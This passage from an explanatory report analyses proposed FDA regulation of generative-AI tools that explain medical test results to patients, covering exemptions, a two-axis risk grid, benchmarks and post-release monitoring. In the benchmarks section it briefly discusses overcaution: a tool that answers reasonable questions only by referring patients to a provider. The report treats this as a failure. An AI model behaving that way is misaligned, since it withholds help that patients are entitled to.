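An LLM that reads only the text of an echocardiogram report is therefore working with medical information. If it measured the ventricle on the ultrasound images, it would be analyzing a medical image. A clinician's report on an ambulatory monitor's recording is also medical information, but the recording itself, of 1.4 million heartbeats, is a pattern.

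The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. The examples from Faruq and Deoras suggest that the line between information and a pattern falls somewhere between daily and hourly readings. Software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements for signs of deterioration fails the first criterion. Software that uses daily readings to predict hospital stays for heart failure fails only the third and fourth. By that standard, the five years of blood tests that Quest AI Companion compares are still information, even though the tool looks for trends in them. Geoffrey Fowler's 6 million heartbeat measurements look much more like a pattern.

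This distinction can't make patient-facing tools exempt, because they fail the third criterion anyway. It could still affect how much evidence they need, since the FDA is considering whether to treat software that processes signals as riskier.

### General information and wellness claims

Software that doesn't qualify for this exemption may still qualify for another. The Cures Act also exempts software that displays test results with general background information, unless the maker intends it to interpret or analyze the results. For example, "Potassium helps your heart and muscles work" is background information, while "Your potassium is slightly high, probably because of your blood pressure medicine" is an interpretation. A chatbot can give both in one paragraph, and the law doesn't specify how much interpretation disqualifies it from this exemption.

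Another exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) explains that the FDA updated its guidance on these wellness products on the same day as its decision-support guidance. A suggestion to walk more because a watch recorded few steps easily fits this exemption. The F that ChatGPT gave Fowler for heart health is harder to classify, because the grade implied a risk of disease.

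The FDA can also decide not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device. Such software can reach patients without the agency reviewing it.

OpenAI's and Quest's statements that their tools don't diagnose matter because the legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use, but they may not settle whether the tools are devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider what their software is likely to tell users as well as what they claim for it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have treated their tools as outside FDA regulation to reconsider, especially if patients use them for health information "framed as educational".

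Almost no company has tested this boundary so far. After the August paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its LLM talks with the patient, but decisions follow a fixed protocol supervised by clinicians, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

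### The August discussion paper

The FDA's device center published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor policy, and the agency explains on its page for the paper that it proposes no policy changes and sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

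Formal rules could be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance only years later. Until then, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products, and it could do so again.

The paper applies only to software that is already a medical device. Covington points out that it doesn't help developers work out whether their software is one. Quest therefore can't tell from the paper's 26 questions whether any of them apply to AI Companion.

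### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
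- fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a medicine

The other axis runs from limited to severe harm if someone relies on a wrong output. For example, an AI system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if both act with equal independence. Providing information can also rank high on this axis. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples of riskier information include advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain, while a suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low.

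*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, a medical device standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. More independence means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But the grid doesn't measure how often the output is wrong, which only testing can show. Two chatbots that answer the same questions would occupy the same place on the grid even if one made ten times as many errors.

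The four positions also fit explanations poorly, because the axis separates supervised from unsupervised actions but doesn't do the same for information. Stanford's drafts and Quest's answers could both count as information that doesn't direct the user, even though a physician reads only Stanford's drafts before the patient does.

### Why patient-facing tools may rank higher

The FDA might account for that difference on the other axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether patient-facing functions carry greater risk because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and whether the same is true when generalists use a tool designed for specialists.

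The overconfidence of volunteers in the Colorado study of scan summaries supports this concern. A patient's inability to check makes harm more likely, not more severe, so it belongs under probability in Lenz's comparison. The FDA could reach the same result either way, because a higher rating for probability or severity puts the tool in a riskier part of the grid.

The same reasoning applies to software that measures something or processes a signal. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA may rank these functions higher even when they give no advice, because users often can't verify the output. A chatbot that interprets a patient's watch data could rank higher on both counts.

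### "Talk to your doctor"

Most health chatbots tell users to consult a doctor, but Hall Render reports that, in the FDA's view, this may not make their advice any less directive. The agency considers an output more directive the more specific, personal or focused on an action it is, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

The reason is easiest to see in an example. This invented message contains no instruction apart from the disclaimer:

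> *Illustration.* Pauses like the one on your heart monitor are usually harmless, and most people with your result wait for their next appointment. This is general information only. Talk to your doctor.

A patient who reads this at night will probably go to bed, because the middle of the message suggests that they don't need to act now and the last sentence doesn't change that. Reassurance also directs people, because they take it to mean that they can safely do nothing. A more useful ending would give a time and a reason, such as "Call your cardiologist's office this morning and ask whether the pause needs treatment." That would make the message more directive, which the patient needs if the advice is right.

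Conversations complicate this further, because a chat may begin with general information and end with advice. A patient who asks what potassium does may well ask next whether a level of 6.4 is dangerous. Crowell & Moring write that the FDA is looking at how to judge such tools over realistic conversations instead of single answers.

### Placing three explanations on the grid

The placements below are the author's reading of the two axes. The FDA has not classified these outputs.

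| Output | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat." | Doesn't direct the user | Limited |
| "Your echocardiogram shows only a mild problem." | Between not directing and directing | Moderate, or severe if the heart disease is serious |
| "The finding on your heart monitor doesn't need emergency care." | Directs an action | Severe |

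The definition is the same for every patient and may not be a device function. An error in it could confuse a patient but would rarely change what they did.

Calling a result mild is harder to classify. The software is repeating an expert's judgment if the cardiologist wrote "mildly reduced", but it has graded the result itself if the report gives only an ejection fraction of 45%. The word "mild" also influences whether the patient calls the doctor, though it contains no advice. If the software called severe aortic stenosis mild, the patient might put off treatment they needed soon.

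The third output is an instruction to the patient, and a wrong one could cause a fatal delay. An instruction to go to the emergency room would have the same place on the grid, because the grid ranks a function by its worst plausible error. The output still counts as information because the patient decides whether to go.

Covington notes that the FDA hasn't described how much testing each part of the grid would require. An expert check would be a sensible minimum for the definition. To test the word "mild", specialists could compare several thousand explanations with the original reports, including many from seriously ill patients. Emergency advice should also require a study of what real patients do after reading it.

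The same chatbot can produce all three outputs within a minute, so its developer would need to have evidence for the riskiest output or stop the chatbot from producing it. Oracle does the latter by barring its portal from giving medical advice, which puts the tool lower on the grid.

### Benchmarks for an explanation tool

The FDA's proposed evaluation resembles the way doctors qualify, with exams first and supervised practice afterward. The exams are benchmarks, sets of test cases that the developer runs without involving patients. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, lists ten elements from the paper. Four of them matter most for explanations:

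| Element | What the FDA would want tested | A relevant failure from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Whether the software recognizes danger in time and resists reassuring too much, with errors in both directions counted | ChatGPT Health told a patient with signs of ketoacidosis to wait |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Whether it avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician when it should | GPT-4 called an effusion "small" when the report gave no size |
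| Handling of numbers | Unit conversions, implausible values and doses adjusted for weight or kidney function | ChatGPT treated a watch's fitness estimate as a measurement |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | Patients felt sure they understood summaries that they had partly misread |

Hall Render reports that the FDA lists unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust among the harms of over-escalation. Another element tests whether the software stays within its intended scope, and counts too many refusals as a failure. Oracle's approach might do badly on that test if it answered reasonable questions only by advising patients to see their provider.

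Another element covers whether a tool's answers stay consistent when the same question is repeated or reworded. ChatGPT's grades for Fowler's heart were too unstable to pass any reasonable version of this test.

None of the ten elements in Innolitics' list is specifically about findings that an explanation leaves out. "Task fidelity" could cover omissions, but they are common enough that they should have their own test. The FDA wants graders to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, and it contemplates using an LLM as the grader on the same terms. But LLM checkers detect omissions poorly, so independence alone would not be enough.

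Developers would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not only the model inside it. Quest, for example, would not be able to rely on Google's test scores for Gemini, because Quest's instructions, data and restrictions also shape the answers. The FDA is considering letting model developers voluntarily submit a file of confidential details about a model's training, known weaknesses and updates. Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

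### Five ways to confirm that it works

Benchmarks can't show how software performs in practice, so the FDA also describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. Innolitics list them in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For an explanation tool, they might work like this:

| Approach | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software explains archived results, and specialists grade the explanations | No patient reads them |
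| Shadow deployment | It explains new results as they arrive, but the explanations stay hidden from patients and their clinicians | It can't show how patients respond |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors ask about prepared results | Actors may give better information than real patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the software handled real cases | Clinicians may overlook errors |
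| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients who use the software, sometimes in a randomized trial | It would need to be very large to detect rare errors |

The NYU study was a retrospective evaluation, and the Xiamen study was prospective but uncontrolled. Neither study tested what happens when patients act on an explanation nobody has checked.

Using actors could be a serious weakness, because an actor who has memorized the case may include the kind of important details that participants in the Oxford-led trial often left out. Untrained volunteers would be a better choice for testing a tool that depends on what patients type.

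According to the Arnold & Porter summary, the FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. That seems right for a tool that only defines medical terms. Omitting one is harder to justify for a tool that tells patients how soon to seek care, because the outcome depends on what they do next.

The FDA also asks what standard to use when a question has no single correct answer. Two possibilities are the consensus of a panel of clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is less clear for test results, because some Stanford clinicians used to send no comment on many of them, so the realistic alternative to an AI explanation may be no explanation. An AI explanation could easily be more helpful than none on average and still leave some patients worse off by falsely reassuring them.

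### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterward

Crowell & Moring describes three kinds of monitoring that the FDA is considering for tools after their release. Developers could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for signs that performance is getting worse. An update to the model could cause such a decline even if the company that sells the tool hasn't changed anything. Developers could also describe some planned changes and get them approved in advance, though Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify precisely enough for this.

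The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for this monitoring. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt companies before they sell anything. Lenz, who advises device companies, is more skeptical that it will happen. The FDA has offered a similar trade before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to accept it, and she thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

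The trade means that patients can receive dangerous explanations before anyone detects a problem. Suppose that 0.5% of a tool's explanations are dangerous, when the acceptable limit is 0.1%, and that 10,000 patients use it each week. Clinicians review a random 200 explanations a week, or 800 over four weeks. If they find at least three dangerous ones, they have good evidence of a problem, because a tool at the limit would produce that many in the sample less than 5% of the time. They have a 76% chance of catching the faulty tool this way, but by then about 200 patients will have received a dangerous explanation.

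If the developer had tested the same tool on 3,000 archived reports, it would have found about 15 dangerous explanations without any patient reading them. Hospitals have huge archives of reports, so this evidence is much cheaper to gather for an explanation tool than for an implant or a new drug. Skipping the test is therefore hard to defend. The trade is more reasonable for conversations, because archived reports can't show what patients will ask or leave out. Even then, the developer could start with a small number of patients, as Alan did with its chatbot.

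### More than 500 comments

The public had until October 19 to respond. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments with competing advice. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Provider groups want developers held responsible for their tools. They have a good argument, because a hospital that buys a chatbot usually can't inspect the model or control its updates. Even the company selling the chatbot may know little about a model it licenses from someone else. But hospitals decide which records the tool can read, which patients can use it and who answers an urgent alert. A developer alone can't monitor those decisions, and the FDA has asked how to divide the work among developers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

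In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for flexibility. Its members include device makers, developers of AI models and health systems, so they are on both sides of the argument about responsibility. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to guide risk management and evidence. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools, discourage investment or cause the US to lose its lead in medical AI. It also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

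That last request could matter most to patients who read their results alone. If a chatbot's maker can keep it outside the definition by describing it as general information, none of the proposed benchmarks or monitoring would apply to it, even if many patients use it to decide whether to see a doctor.

### California and the European Union

California regulates disclosure instead of accuracy. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must tell the patient that AI wrote the message and how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

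Stanford therefore doesn't have to label a draft that its physician has reviewed, while a California hospital that sends explanations without review must label them. The label is a useful warning, especially in a portal where patients might assume that their doctor has seen the text. But the law doesn't require evidence that the explanation is accurate, and it doesn't measure the quality of the review that makes a label unnecessary. It also doesn't cover patients who paste their results into ChatGPT.

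EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that advises professionals. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A tool that helps patients decide what to do about an echocardiogram could fall under this rule, and a separate regulation covers software for laboratory tests. But whether EU device law applies also depends on the purpose the maker gives its product, so a general chatbot can remain outside it even when patients use it to interpret their results.
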